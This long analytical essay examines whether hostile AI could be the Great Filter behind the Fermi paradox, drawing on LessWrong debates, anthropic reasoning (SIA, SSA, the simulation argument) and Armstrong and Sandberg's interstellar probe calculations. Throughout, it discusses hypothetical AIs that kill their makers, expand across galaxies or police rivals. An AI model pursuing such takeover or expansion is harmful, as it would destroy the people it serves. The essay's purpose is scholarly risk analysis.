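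Those figures do not separate AI from other kinds of self-destruction, so the following example uses invented numbers to do so. Suppose someone considers three hypotheses and thinks there is a 1% chance that expanding AIs would go unnoticed, perhaps because they all started too recently.

| Hypothesis | Belief before looking | Probability of silence | Belief after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations are rare | 40% | 1 | 66% |
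| Common, but ended by an AI that expands | 40% | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| Common, but ended silently by something else | 20% | 1 | 33% |

The new beliefs in the last column come from multiplying each initial belief by the probability of silence, which gives 0.4, 0.004 and 0.2, and then dividing each result by their total, 0.604. The belief that AI explains the silence falls from 40% to under 1%. If an expanding AI had a 10% chance of escaping notice, that belief would still fall to about 6%.

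The chance that our own AI kills us has to be calculated separately. Suppose this person thinks that chance is 50% if civilizations are rare. On the second hypothesis our AI almost certainly kills us, and on the third something else kills us first. Before looking at the sky, the danger from AI is 50% of 40%, plus 40%, or 60%. Afterwards it is 50% of 66%, plus 0.7%, or about 34%. So the 2011 argument does lower this person's estimate of the danger, because they had taken seriously the idea that AI has killed civilizations all over the galaxy.

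For someone who began with 90% for rarity and 5% for each of the others, the estimated danger falls from 50% to 47%. If we are nearly alone, the sky will be silent whether our own AI turns out to be deadly or harmless. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore 1, as it was for the neighbour who might have been at work or on holiday. The initial estimate of danger has to come from what we know about machines, and someone who thinks it should be 90% rather than 50% can keep that view.

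People have continued to make the 2011 argument. A later LessWrong post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, argues that unless humanity is unique, something must stop civilizations before they grow much further, and that it cannot be machines that consume resources without limit. The post concludes that there is no good reason to worry about the conventional AI scenarios and a lot of reason to worry about the Great Filter. This argument depends mostly on humanity not being unique, but if the filter is early, we should expect humanity to be close to unique in the observable universe.

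### From an aside to a dilemma

Many LessWrong readers learned of the visibility argument because of a parenthetical remark by Hanson. In a post urging people to expect a substantial chance of disaster, he added that the disaster couldn't be a hostile AI because a hostile AI should be visible. Gregory Lewis, writing as Thrasymachus, expanded the remark in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012), which he republished under his own name as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015).

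Lewis argued that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should regard AI as the main existential risk, because the civilizations stopped by the filter have left no expanding AIs behind. Someone confident that AI is the main risk should place more of the filter in the past. Otherwise, many civilizations would have reached our stage, and some of their machines would have reached us.

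Lewis knew that this argument leaves room for a serious danger from AI. In his example, one planet in a googol (10^100) might produce intelligent life, and only one in ten of the resulting civilizations might get through its intelligence explosion safely. He still took the silence as substantial evidence that AI makes up a smaller share of the total risk. That inference holds for people who think a late filter is likely, but his own example shows why it doesn't hold for everyone else. Another commenter made the same point by suggesting that the post's title should have said hostile AI can't be the *only* filter.

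Yudkowsky commented that Lewis's conclusion was "standard belief among SIAI [Singularity Institute] rationalists" and that, as far as he could recall, none of them had ever thought otherwise. His messages from 1999 are consistent with this. He had written on Overcoming Bias that the prospect of an intelligence explosion makes the Great Filter more puzzling, but he didn't consider this much of an objection to the prospect because the filter is very puzzling anyway.

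Readers then wondered who held the view Lewis was refuting, that hostile AI is the filter. One thought it absurd on its face, because it requires every robotic civilization to decide not to colonize the galaxy, which is no easier to believe than every biological civilization deciding not to. A reader who had welcomed Lewis's post was asked to name anyone who held the view and found only refutations. Someone else named the futurist George Dvorsky and Wikipedia's article on the Fermi paradox, which listed a badly programmed superintelligence among its explanations. Another comment suggested that critics had assumed that people who fear AI must endorse any argument that makes it look more threatening. Several papers from 2023 onwards do, however, name AI as the filter.

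In August 2014, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the visibility argument into a dilemma in a short LessWrong post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. He argued that an AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must stop civilizations before they develop one. If AI is easy to develop, humanity could already have done it or could be about to. That leaves hardly any room for a filter between us and AI, so the filter must be behind us. The only alternative is that AI is hard to develop.

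One of the first replies accepted the reasoning but found the conclusion too strong. If there is a Great Filter, something surprising happens somewhere, so it is risky to discard a possibility merely because it sounds unlikely. We might have misunderstood astrophysics, for example. Armstrong's word "easily" therefore needs better support than a best guess about the future normally would. He had some support, including an estimate that six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes to every galaxy we could ever reach. Several commenters asked whether a hostile AI would want to launch them, which the estimate doesn't address.

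### Machines that stay at home

An AI would explain the silence if it killed its makers and then did nothing anyone could see. In the worked example, this would move AI from the second row to the third, where silence is certain. Readers of Lewis and Armstrong suggested many ways an AI could do this.

Any proposed Great Filter has to meet Hart's standard of having almost no exceptions. The blogger Scott Alexander applied this standard in *Don't fear the Filter* (May 2014) and pointed out that most of the popular candidates would have a great many exceptions. He thought hostile AI might in theory be thorough enough, but found it hard to believe that it would destroy almost every advanced civilization. The standard is harder for hostile AI to meet than for war, because the AI must kill practically everyone and then, in practically every case, not spread into space.

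An AI with local goals might not spread through space, but it could still have a reason to send out probes. One of Lewis's readers imagined an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It could stimulate the pleasure centres of everyone's brain, find a way to blow up the Sun, and switch itself off. A commenter objected that an AI designed to be as certain as possible of its success would have a reason to continue, since it might have made a mistake about the Sun or aliens might repair it, and probes would take few resources. The commenter pictured human scientists examining an alien probe and discovering that its purpose was to return to a star that exploded ten thousand years ago and make sure it had really exploded.

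A reader of Armstrong's post gave a better reason to expect hostile AIs to have local goals. Most would presumably be either failed attempts at safe AI or weapons. People who care about safety would try to limit a prototype's goals to their own planet, and weapons designers would have little reason to build a machine whose goals extended to other solar systems. The usual reply is that more energy helps with any goal. The reader was not convinced, because energy from another star takes years to arrive and would be of little use to a fast machine with a local goal. Others then pointed out that a local goal can still be unlimited, such as packing as much of some substance as possible into one region. Even a machine with a modest target could keep using resources to become slightly more certain that it had hit it. The reader accepted both points.

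These are good points about machines that maximize something, including their own confidence. But an engineer could also build a machine that stops when it is 99% sure, and nothing in decision theory forbids this. So some hostile AIs might well never expand into space, but many others still could. If a million civilizations had built hostile AIs and 99.9% of the machines had purely local goals, a thousand would still have expanded. The person who first suggested local goals to Lewis acknowledged this problem in the same comment.

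The same arithmetic applies to machines that stop or break down. An AI with orders to make a trillion paperclips might kill everyone along the way, reach a trillion and shut down. A narrow but very capable system might kill a civilization without having any goal of outlasting it. One commenter thought engineers could leave out any desire for survival or expansion, and imagined millions of AIs sitting idle while their home worlds died. Someone else cited a claim that every sufficiently rational AI will kill itself. Even if that were true, a civilization could have released a simple replicator, such as an asteroid-mining robot with a light sail, before it built the AI, and nobody has seen those either.

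Another suggestion was an AI that destroys all life on its planet to minimize suffering. But such a machine would probably realize that life could arise elsewhere and take steps to prevent it, in which case we would not be here. Many goals that seem to give a machine no reason to care about other stars do give it a reason, because of what others might do there.

Another argument was that perhaps nobody expands at all. Modern rulers are far richer than the pharaohs and have much better building technology, but none in the past century has had a tomb comparable to the pyramids. Similarly, many civilizations might be able to colonize the galaxy without any of them wanting to. If the number of civilizations is finite, the number that expand could be zero. It is true that people do not do everything they can. But one fashion among the rulers of one species, over a few thousand years, is not much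 evidence about how every machine built by any species would behave.

### Police and fugitives

A single early civilization could force all later ones to comply, so they would not need to agree. One commenter imagined that the galaxy's first lasting civilization arose many millions of years before the second and wanted both to expand and to preserve. In this scenario, it now has outposts deep in the crust of every planet, including Earth, and anyone who becomes able and willing to turn the galaxy into fast-food outlets, the commenter's example, suddenly disappears. Another comment, in the exchange with Yudkowsky, conceded that we might live in a similar zone, whose owners let species get as far as ours but no further. Its writer didn't know what humanity should do in that case and hoped for "a hidden rarity factor" instead.

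Armstrong gave the idea some support. He observed that many moralities would lead an AI not to colonize the universe, but very few would lead it to let potential rivals do so. An AI with no wish to use the stars might therefore still travel to all of them to keep others away. This would explain the silence by a single civilization's decision, whereas explaining it by local goals requires millions of decisions. It would also make an empty sky certain.

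The weakness of this explanation is that we have no prior reason to believe it. The police must be everywhere, leave no trace that astronomers can detect, and prefer guarding resources to using them. In 1998 Hanson doubted a similar nature reserve hypothesis because it would need so much policing. Superintelligence makes the policing easier, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to want it. Hostile AI also wouldn't be the filter in this scenario, because the police would have stopped the machines that killed their makers, among other things.

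A commenter on Lewis's post observed that whoever starts expanding first would probably win any later conflict, but that nobody can be sure of being first. Several AIs might therefore be spreading through the galaxy now, all keeping quiet for fear of an older one. The objection was that it is difficult to expand while hiding, because a civilization that uses the energy of many stars gives off waste heat that is hard to conceal.

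Another reader answered with a game. A hundred players sit in separate rooms, and one is the strongest, though nobody knows which. Each player chooses to expand or hide. If the strongest player expands, that player gets a large prize, L, and the rest get nothing. If the strongest player hides, everyone who hides gets a small prize, S, and everyone who expands gets nothing.

If all the others hide, hiding gets you S for certain, while expanding gets you L only if you are the strongest, a 1 in 100 chance. Hiding is better unless L is worth more than 100 times S. Universal hiding is therefore stable if players are cautious enough about risk, even when the large prize contains more resources than all the small ones put together. But if all the others expand, you get nothing unless you are the strongest, and in that case L is better than S, so expanding is better. Universal expansion is therefore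 also stable, and only universal hiding would produce silence.

The silent outcome also requires every player to be cautious. An AI that values a second galaxy as much as the first would give up safety for a 1% chance at a prize worth more than 100 times as much, and the paperclip maker is usually described as this type of AI. If the strongest player is like this, we should no longer expect a silent sky.

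### Expansion near the speed of light

The most persistent objection is that AIs do expand, but we would not see them. A reader of Lewis's post compared his argument to saying that giant asteroids can't wipe out civilizations because none has hit us. If one had, we would not be here to discuss it. Similarly, anyone who can ask why we see no sign of aliens lives on a planet that no AI has yet taken apart.

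Whether we should expect to see an AI before it arrives depends on how fast it travels. The light from its first activities reaches us before its machines do, and we could see it coming only in between. If the machines set out from the far side of the galaxy, 100,000 light-years away, and travel at half the speed of light, we have 100,000 years to notice. At 99% of light speed we have about 1,000 years, and at 99.9% only about 100.

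The commenter who proposed this thought that a civilization would build a superintelligence less than 200 years after becoming detectable from other stars. Civilizations and the machines that followed them would then be visible only briefly. Even if every one of them had started an expansion, a young civilization like ours would still expect to see an empty sky.

Probes would have to travel very close to the speed of light, because at much slower speeds the warning of their arrival would last thousands of years. Much of the discussion was therefore about whether such speeds are possible. At 99.9% of light speed, an object's energy is about 22 times its energy at rest, and particle accelerators already take single particles to 7,500 times. Nobody knew how to stop a probe at its destination, though suggestions included magnetic fields and sending a small black hole ahead to clear the way. One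 commenter preferred machines made of light, which would never need to slow down. Another objected that these would make poor computers because beams of light hardly interact with each other.

The better reply accepts that a hostile AI would expand this fast. If civilizations are common and produce such AIs, the galaxy fills up early. If the first one in the Milky Way had appeared five billion years ago, it would have occupied the whole galaxy about 100,000 years later, and any other civilization here would have had to arise before it arrived. Almost every civilization that saw an empty sky would therefore have seen it when the universe was much younger. We see one about 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, which is surprisingly late on this hypothesis. A commenter on Armstrong's post remarked that the Fermi paradox then becomes the question of why our universe is so old.

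A hostile AI that expanded slowly would be visible in the sky, and one that expanded fast would have prevented us from existing. If such AIs were common, hardly anyone should be in our position today, so our own existence is part of the evidence. The original proposer came to see the strength of this argument. On the proposer's view, most young civilizations should appear early in the universe's history, and it was worrying that we seem to be a young civilization that appeared late.

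Another of Armstrong's readers objected that some civilizations will be late and lucky, perhaps because they are very far from the others, and that we may be one of them. Calling this improbable assumes that we could equally well have been any civilization in history, and the reader saw no reason to believe that. This is the right assumption to question. How surprised we should be to find ourselves here now depends on how to reason from the fact of our own existence, which was the subject of Grace's thesis. But luck of this kind could be used to defend any hypothesis. If our being here requires a great deal of luck when fast AIs are common, and none when civilizations are rare, that is normally a reason to prefer rarity.

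### How hard is AI?

If these ways out of Armstrong's dilemma are as narrow as they look, the remaining question is how hard AI is. The filter can lie ahead of us and before AI only if AI is hard for every civilization. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that at least a few species might have brains that are relatively easy to scan and simulate. Those species could create uploads, speed them up and improve them, and so reach superintelligence even if nobody could design it from scratch.

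Building an AI must also stay hard for a very long time if its difficulty is to explain the silence. A delay of 10,000 years would not be enough, because many civilizations would have had a head start of billions of years. Either civilizations must never solve the problem, or something else must nearly always destroy them while they are working on it.

A reader of Armstrong's post proposed a version of this that involved no great difficulty. If AI is 50 years away and species tend to die just before developing it, that would suggest humans will go extinct within 50 years. A commenter replied that civilizations probably make discoveries in different orders. A deadly invention that came shortly before AI on one planet would come long after it on another, and the second planet's civilization would have filled the galaxy. The proposal works only if the invention is practically a prerequisite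 for AI, and the commenter suggested AI-powered weapons or something to do with the internet.

When Armstrong wrote, a reasonable person could believe that machine intelligence was centuries away, but that is now difficult to believe. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro proved a conjecture about sets of whole numbers that Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi had posed in 1966. It used an approach that mathematicians had passed over since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935.

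The proof does not show that anyone can build the AI in Armstrong's argument, which must be able to colonize the universe. No present system could design, launch and run a fleet of interstellar probes, and progress might stall before one can. But the "AI is hard" half of the dilemma holds only if practically every civilization that reaches our present stage stalls there for good. Anyone who accepts the rest of Armstrong's reasoning should now give more weight to an early filter, or to a disaster that strikes after a civilization builds systems like today's but before it builds a machine that can leave its solar system.

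## What anthropic reasoning adds, 2010 to 2021

In March 2010 Hanson sharply raised his estimate of the danger facing humanity, without any new astronomical evidence. Grace had pointed out that a principle he already accepted, about what people should infer from their own existence, implies that most of the Great Filter lies ahead. She later used the same principle to argue that a superintelligence is unlikely to fill the universe.

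Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a particular situation. Philosophers have never agreed on its rules.

### Two ways to reason from your own existence

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the principle that you should favour possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. In the post *SIA doomsday* (23 March 2010), Grace illustrated it with an experimenter who tosses a fair coin, then creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads. All you know is that the experiment created you. Under SIA, you should think heads twice as likely as tails, because heads produces twice as many people you might be. Grace acknowledged that many people would still put the odds at fifty-fifty.

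The main rival is the self-sampling assumption, or SSA, under which you reason as if you had been drawn at random from all the actual observers in a chosen "reference class". Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain it with another coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Before you learn your room number, the probability of heads under SSA is 50%. Suppose you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. You were certain to be in one of them if the coin landed heads but had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so you should now be about 99% confident of heads.

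Someone who also uses SIA gets even odds instead. They start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it produces 100 times as many people. Their room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, which cancels this out.

If you replace the room numbers with people's order of birth, SSA leads to the "doomsday argument" of Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. About 109 billion people have lived so far. If there will eventually be 100 quadrillion, we are among roughly the first millionth, which looks like a strange coincidence, whereas our position is unremarkable if humanity dies out soon. Under SSA, our early position is therefore strong evidence that humanity will die out soon. SIA cancels this evidence just as it cancels the evidence from the room number, which is why Hanson had adopted SIA in 1998.

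### Grace's three worlds

In *Very Bad News* (2010), Hanson reprinted Grace's diagram of three possible worlds. Each world has three planets, and a planet can pass through three stages. Humanity is at the middle stage, and the last is expansion into space.

| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach the first stage | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that reach the last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
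| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between life and intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between intelligence and expansion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

In each world, one planet reaches the last stage, because the silence suggests that expansion is rare but doesn't show that it is impossible. Grace began by treating the three worlds as equally likely, then used SIA to weight them by the number of places in each, which gives 3 : 5 : 7. But we also know that we are at the middle stage, which contains only 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 of the places in the three worlds. Multiplying by these fractions gives 1 : 1 : 3. Five planets in the diagram reach our stage, and three of them are in the world with the late filter, so the probability that we live in that world rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

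With a realistic number of planets, the result is much more extreme. If each world had a million planets and one of them still got through, the ratio would be 1 : 1 : 1,000,000. The filter doesn't have to be a single step either. SIA favours any world where many planets get as far as we have, and most of the filter in such a world must come later.

Hanson wrote that he was "drastically" increasing his estimate of existential risk. He had adopted SIA to escape one doomsday argument, and it had led him to another. SIA cancels the original argument, which compares worlds that have the same number of people in our position but different numbers after us. It doesn't cancel Grace's argument, because her worlds differ in how many people are in our position, and SIA favours the world with the most.

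Under SSA, the result depends on the reference class. If the class includes every place in the diagram, the three worlds get weights of 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7, and the late filter's probability rises to 45%. If the class includes only civilizations at our stage, every member is in our position in all three worlds, so the probability stays at 33%.

In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace compared the principles with a third, which Neal proposed in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Neal asks how probable it is that somebody, somewhere, has exactly your memories. A larger population makes such a person more likely to exist, so the answers are usually close to those of SIA. Grace thought that at most one of the three principles could be correct, but found that all three imply a higher risk of extinction than people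 otherwise believe, although SSA gives different results in some cases. She concluded that people should raise their estimates of the risk without waiting for philosophers to settle which principle is correct.

In *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics, thought the argument was mistaken because we know far more about ourselves than our stage of development. We also know Earth's history, mass and distance from the Sun, and no other planet within any reasonable distance matches all of that. There is one such planet whether the filter is early or late, so SIA should not change how likely we think each is.

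He later withdrew the objection, because it assumed that we would exist in either case. Suppose there are four planets, and life arises on one of them if the filter is early and on all four if it is late. Then Earth has a 1 in 4 chance of producing us if the filter is early, and is certain to produce us if it is late. Our existence therefore favours the late filter by four to one, however much we know about Earth.

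### A formula, and a possible test

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, derived a similar result from a model in which some civilizations expand from galaxy to galaxy. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations like ours appear, q the probability that one of them goes on to expand, and v the speed of its expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. The number of civilizations that arise today and find their surroundings empty is then proportional to

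γ × e^(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the share of space that nobody has taken yet. Olson and Ord had almost no idea what γ is, so they treated every order of magnitude as equally likely. Adding up over all of them leaves 1/(qv³). Someone who accepts SIA should therefore divide their initial probability for each value of q by q, divide their probability for each value of v by v³, and rescale.

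Suppose you consider two possibilities equally likely, that half of all civilizations like ours expand and that one in 200 does. Under SIA you should favour the lower figure by 100 to 1. That also means lowering your estimate of the chance that civilizations survive, not just the chance that survivors choose to expand. If q, the chance that a civilization expands, is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that a survivor expands, the same calculation applies to each factor.

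The maximum practical speed of interstellar travel can be used to test SIA. Under SIA, someone who initially thinks 0.1 and 0.9 of the speed of light are equally likely maximums should become about 99.9% confident of the slower one. If engineers find that much faster travel is practical, something is wrong with SIA or with the model, and the pessimism about survival loses its support too. Slow progress would be weak evidence for SIA, though, because many engineers who have never heard of it also expect interstellar travel to be difficult.

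### Why expanding AI becomes less likely

In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace added SIA to her point that an AI explosion in our future would put the whole filter behind us. We would then be the first civilization in our region to get this far, whereas without such an explosion there may be many like ours. SIA favours the possibility with many civilizations, and the effect is as large as the extra past filter that an AI explosion would require.

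So the same principle can raise the estimated risk of extinction and lower the estimated risk from an expanding AI. The following figures use Grace's three worlds, with the added assumption that a hostile AI is responsible for half of all expansions.

| Fate of a civilization at our stage | 3 planets, without SIA | 3 planets, with SIA | A million planets, without SIA | A million planets, with SIA |
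|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never spreads | 22% | 40% | 33% | over 99.999% |
| It spreads | 39% | 30% | 33% | 0.00015% |
| Its hostile AI spreads | 39% | 30% | 33% | 0.00015% |

If every civilization in the top row dies out, the total risk of extinction with three planets rises from 61% to 70%, even though the part due to expanding AI falls. With a million planets, extinction becomes almost certain, and expanding AI accounts for almost none of the risk. The chance that humanity spreads through space falls by just as much.

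The title of Grace's post is therefore broader than her argument. An AI that kills its makers and then breaks down, or never leaves its planet, belongs in the top row, which SIA makes more likely. Anyone who accepts the argument should worry less about the paperclip maker and more about deadly machines that leave no trace.

Under SSA, doomsday arguments lead to opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, depending on whether AIs belong in the reference class. If they do, an explosion that filled the universe with AIs would make us extraordinarily unusual, since nearly all observers would live after it. We should then be confident that no such explosion is coming. If only humans count, an explosion that soon ended humanity would make our place in history normal, and we should strongly expect one.

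Kipping reasons that SIA leads us to expect a crowded universe, which the silence seems to contradict, so its supporters need something that suppresses observers. He suggests that this tacitly supports a destructive infection that spreads between the stars. But such an infection would also remove civilizations at our stage, or stop them from arising, and SIA favours worlds that contain many of them. An obstacle that stops each civilization separately, after it reaches our stage, would explain the silence without reducing the number that get this far.

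### Is a late filter bad news, and can anyone escape it?

Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, replied to Hanson in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*. He imagined a being that will toss a coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads, but lets you choose whether this happens in one minute or five years. You should obviously choose five years.

In a harder version, the being tossed the coin a million years ago, after predicting whether you would press a button. If the coin landed heads and the being predicted you would press, Earth blows up when you do. If it landed heads and the being predicted you would not press, Earth blew up a million years ago. Wei Dai thought you should still press, because refusing would have meant an even chance that humanity never existed. He argued that if we would choose a late filter over an early one, it makes no sense to be disappointed to learn that the filter is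 late.

Hanson answered that this might be right from a "God-view", but that people who already know they exist and have passed every earlier obstacle should find it discouraging that the biggest ones are still to come. Another commenter agreed that a late coin toss is better than an early one, but pointed out that an early toss we have already won is better than either. Hanson's argument is stronger, because what we would choose for the universe as a whole is a different question from what we should expect to happen to us.

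Wei Dai wanted to replace SIA and SSA with "updateless decision theory", in which you choose as if you were deciding for every copy of yourself in every possible universe. Oddly, this leads back to Hanson's advice. Money spent on preventing late disasters is wasted in universes where the filter is early, but more copies of us live in universes where it is late, so someone who cares about the total good across all universes can still justify the spending.

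In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote often about AI risk, addressed whether the spending could work by comparing our position to a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised because he already knew they would meet in Aleppo, a prediction that took the man's escape into account.

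If almost every civilization like ours fails, almost none of them adopts a plan that works, so the fact that we have adopted a plan is evidence that it won't work. Suppose one civilization in a million gets through, and half of all civilizations build refuges. Even if every success came from that half, only two in a million refuge builders would succeed. To expect a plan to work, we would need good reason to think that hardly anyone else had tried anything as good. Shulman thought that knowing about the Great Filter was too common to meet this condition, but that a plan made possible only by some bizarre fluke might meet it.

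Trying to survive can still be worthwhile, even though this is a reason to expect failure. As Shulman recognized, the refuges in the example could double a civilization's chances and still leave them tiny. The argument also applies only to people who are already confident that a large filter lies ahead. If the filter is early, there may be no failed civilizations to learn from.

### Are we in a simulation?

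Shulman and Bostrom noticed a further consequence of SIA, which undermines Grace's conclusion. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that an advanced civilization might run simulations containing enormous numbers of conscious people. If some of those people have experiences like ours, they could greatly outnumber the unsimulated people with such experiences. SIA favours worlds with more observers in our situation, so even a small initial probability that such simulations exist becomes near certainty.

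Xu and Shulman (2021) applied this to the filter in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. Suppose an expanding civilization would simulate, per galaxy, a trillion times as many people like us as would live in a galaxy full of young civilizations that all fail. Other things being equal, SIA then favours expansion and simulation over the late filter by a trillion to one. It favours worlds in which enough civilizations get through the filter to use nearly all the available resources. Beyond that point, more young civilizations would add very little to the number of people like us, so SIA no longer gives a strong reason to think that most of them fail. Xu and Shulman did not endorse SIA, but they argued that anyone willing to accept its case for a late filter should also be willing to accept its case for simulation.

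Grace had found that SIA counts against machines powerful enough to fill the universe. But such machines would make vast simulations easier to run, and once those simulations are considered, SIA counts in favour of AI being feasible. Shulman and Bostrom thought this arguably made her argument moot.

One reader replied that Xu and Shulman's argument gives us no more reason for optimism about our own future. If we live in unsimulated reality, the simulated people are irrelevant and the late-filter argument applies in full. If we live in a simulation, it will probably end early, because simulating a civilization takes vastly more computing power once it has spread to the stars. Another reader added that our choices matter far more if we are not in a simulation, so people who care about the consequences should mostly plan for that case.

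These are good replies to anyone who finds the simulation argument comforting, but they don't restore Grace's argument as an explanation of the silence. If we are in a simulation, the empty sky is simulated too, so we can learn little from it about what happens to real civilizations.

### The price of each principle

The most famous objection to SIA is Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". In it, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely.

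Shulman and Bostrom gave an example more relevant to the filter. Suppose intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and all the biological evidence favours the view that it is rare by a trillion trillion to one. A believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is common. Grace's argument has the same weakness, because it can outweigh almost anything biologists might discover about hard steps in Earth's past.

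Philosophers were arguing about SIA long before Grace applied it to the filter. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, an early critique, found the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive. SIA's defenders reply that the alternatives are worse. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, imagines a bomb that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. Otherwise the world will probably last a very long time and contain a huge number of people. If our early place in history is strong evidence that there won't be many people after us, we should expect the number to be 47. Adelstein finds this absurd and argues that only SIA avoids it. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, also prefers SIA and suggests considering whether to accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion.

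Adelstein's example is a strong objection to SSA when the reference class includes future people. His larger claim, that every alternative to SIA has the same problem, depends on the assumption that you could have found yourself at some other point in history. He defends that assumption at length, but some critics of both principles reject it. They think reasoning starts from the fact that you are this person at this time, and that it makes no sense to ask how likely that was.

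In *The Noonday argument* (2023), the astronomer Brian Lacki argues against assuming that we are typical. He begins with a parody: if Copernicus taught us that we are not at the centre of things, then we are probably not near the midpoint of history. About 109 billion people have been born, so we can be 95% sure that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion.

His serious objection is that SSA-style reasoning penalizes a theory for every additional observer who is distinguishable from you, so it most favors the theory that you are the only person in the world. He also finds SIA presumptuous, in the opposite direction. In his own framework, facts about who and where you are do not directly support one physical theory over another, so he concludes that we cannot use observations of ourselves to work out what extraterrestrials are like. If he is right, we cannot infer from our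 existence that the universe is full of doomed civilizations.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose multiplying the probability that someone with your exact memories exists by the probability of picking that person from the whole population. The first probability rises with population size and the second falls, so the rule has no built-in preference for larger populations. Applied to all the places in Grace's diagram, it gives the late filter 45%, the same as SSA. They argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough, but they have not yet developed the formal theory.

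Grace was right that people can change their estimates before this dispute ends, but how far they change them should depend on the dispute. A simple approach is to average the estimates that each principle gives, weighted by how much you trust the principle. Suppose you think there is a one in three chance that SIA is correct, and you set simulations aside. If you would give a late filter a 20% chance without SIA, and SIA would make it practically certain, your estimate would rise to about 47%. If you would give a hostile AI that fills the universe a 30% chance without SIA, and SIA would reduce that to practically nothing, your estimate would fall to 20%.

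## Would an expanding AI be visible? Estimates and searches since 2013

Both the visibility argument and the anthropic arguments start from the claim that the sky is empty. They assume that an AI expanding through space would have reached us by now or been noticed by astronomers. In 2010 Grace and Hanson largely took this for granted. In 2013 Armstrong and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg calculated how hard such an expansion would be, and astronomers have since searched stars and galaxies for the heat the machines would give off. Expansion looks easier than most people would guess, but the searches have ruled out less than the claim of an empty sky implies.

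### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy that can still be reached before the expansion of the universe carries it away. The paper soon got attention in the rationalist community, and in 2014 MIRI published an interview about its calculations, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed any machine that is consistent with known physics and that people might plausibly build one day. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy any natural process and automate any task they can do.

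The first requirement is energy, which they proposed to get by taking Mercury apart and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which is more than a mirror needs. The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A tenth of the power would be used to lift material into space, where it would become new collectors after five years. These would supply power to lift more material, so the swarm would grow exponentially. Mercury would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

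Armstrong and Sandberg settled on 30 grams for a self-replicating machine, including the AI and its manipulator arms. A detailed design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes, but the smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn can use sunlight to grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

A fixed launcher, such as a magnetic gun or a laser, would bring each probe up to speed, so the probe has to carry fuel only for stopping. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

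speed lost = c × tanh(u × ln(m₀/m₁))

Here c is the speed of light, u is the speed of the exhaust as a fraction of c, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass afterwards. For a fusion rocket, u is about 0.084. To stop from 80% of light speed, the rocket must be about 450,000 times as heavy before braking as afterwards, so a 30-gram machine needs a probe of about 14 tonnes, which the paper rounds up to 15.

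At such speeds a speck of dust hits like a grenade. For one probe to arrive on average, the number to send is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous specks per unit of volume. With a front of one square centimetre, the fastest probes need an R of about 31, which they rounded up to 40. The slower ones need fewer than two.

| How the probe stops | Launch speed | Mass of probe | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Sunlight needed |
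|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

Probes without a rocket would rely on the expansion of the universe, which slows them relative to very distant galaxies.

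The six hours in the title are for the fusion design. Each 15-tonne probe carries 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, so all 1.52 billion probes carry 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The launcher wastes half of its energy, so it needs twice that much. The collectors deliver a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is enough to supply it in 21,600 seconds, or six hours. This is only the time needed to power the launch, and the longest journeys would take billions of years. With a 500-tonne machine as the payload, the same launch would use 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still very little on an astronomical scale.

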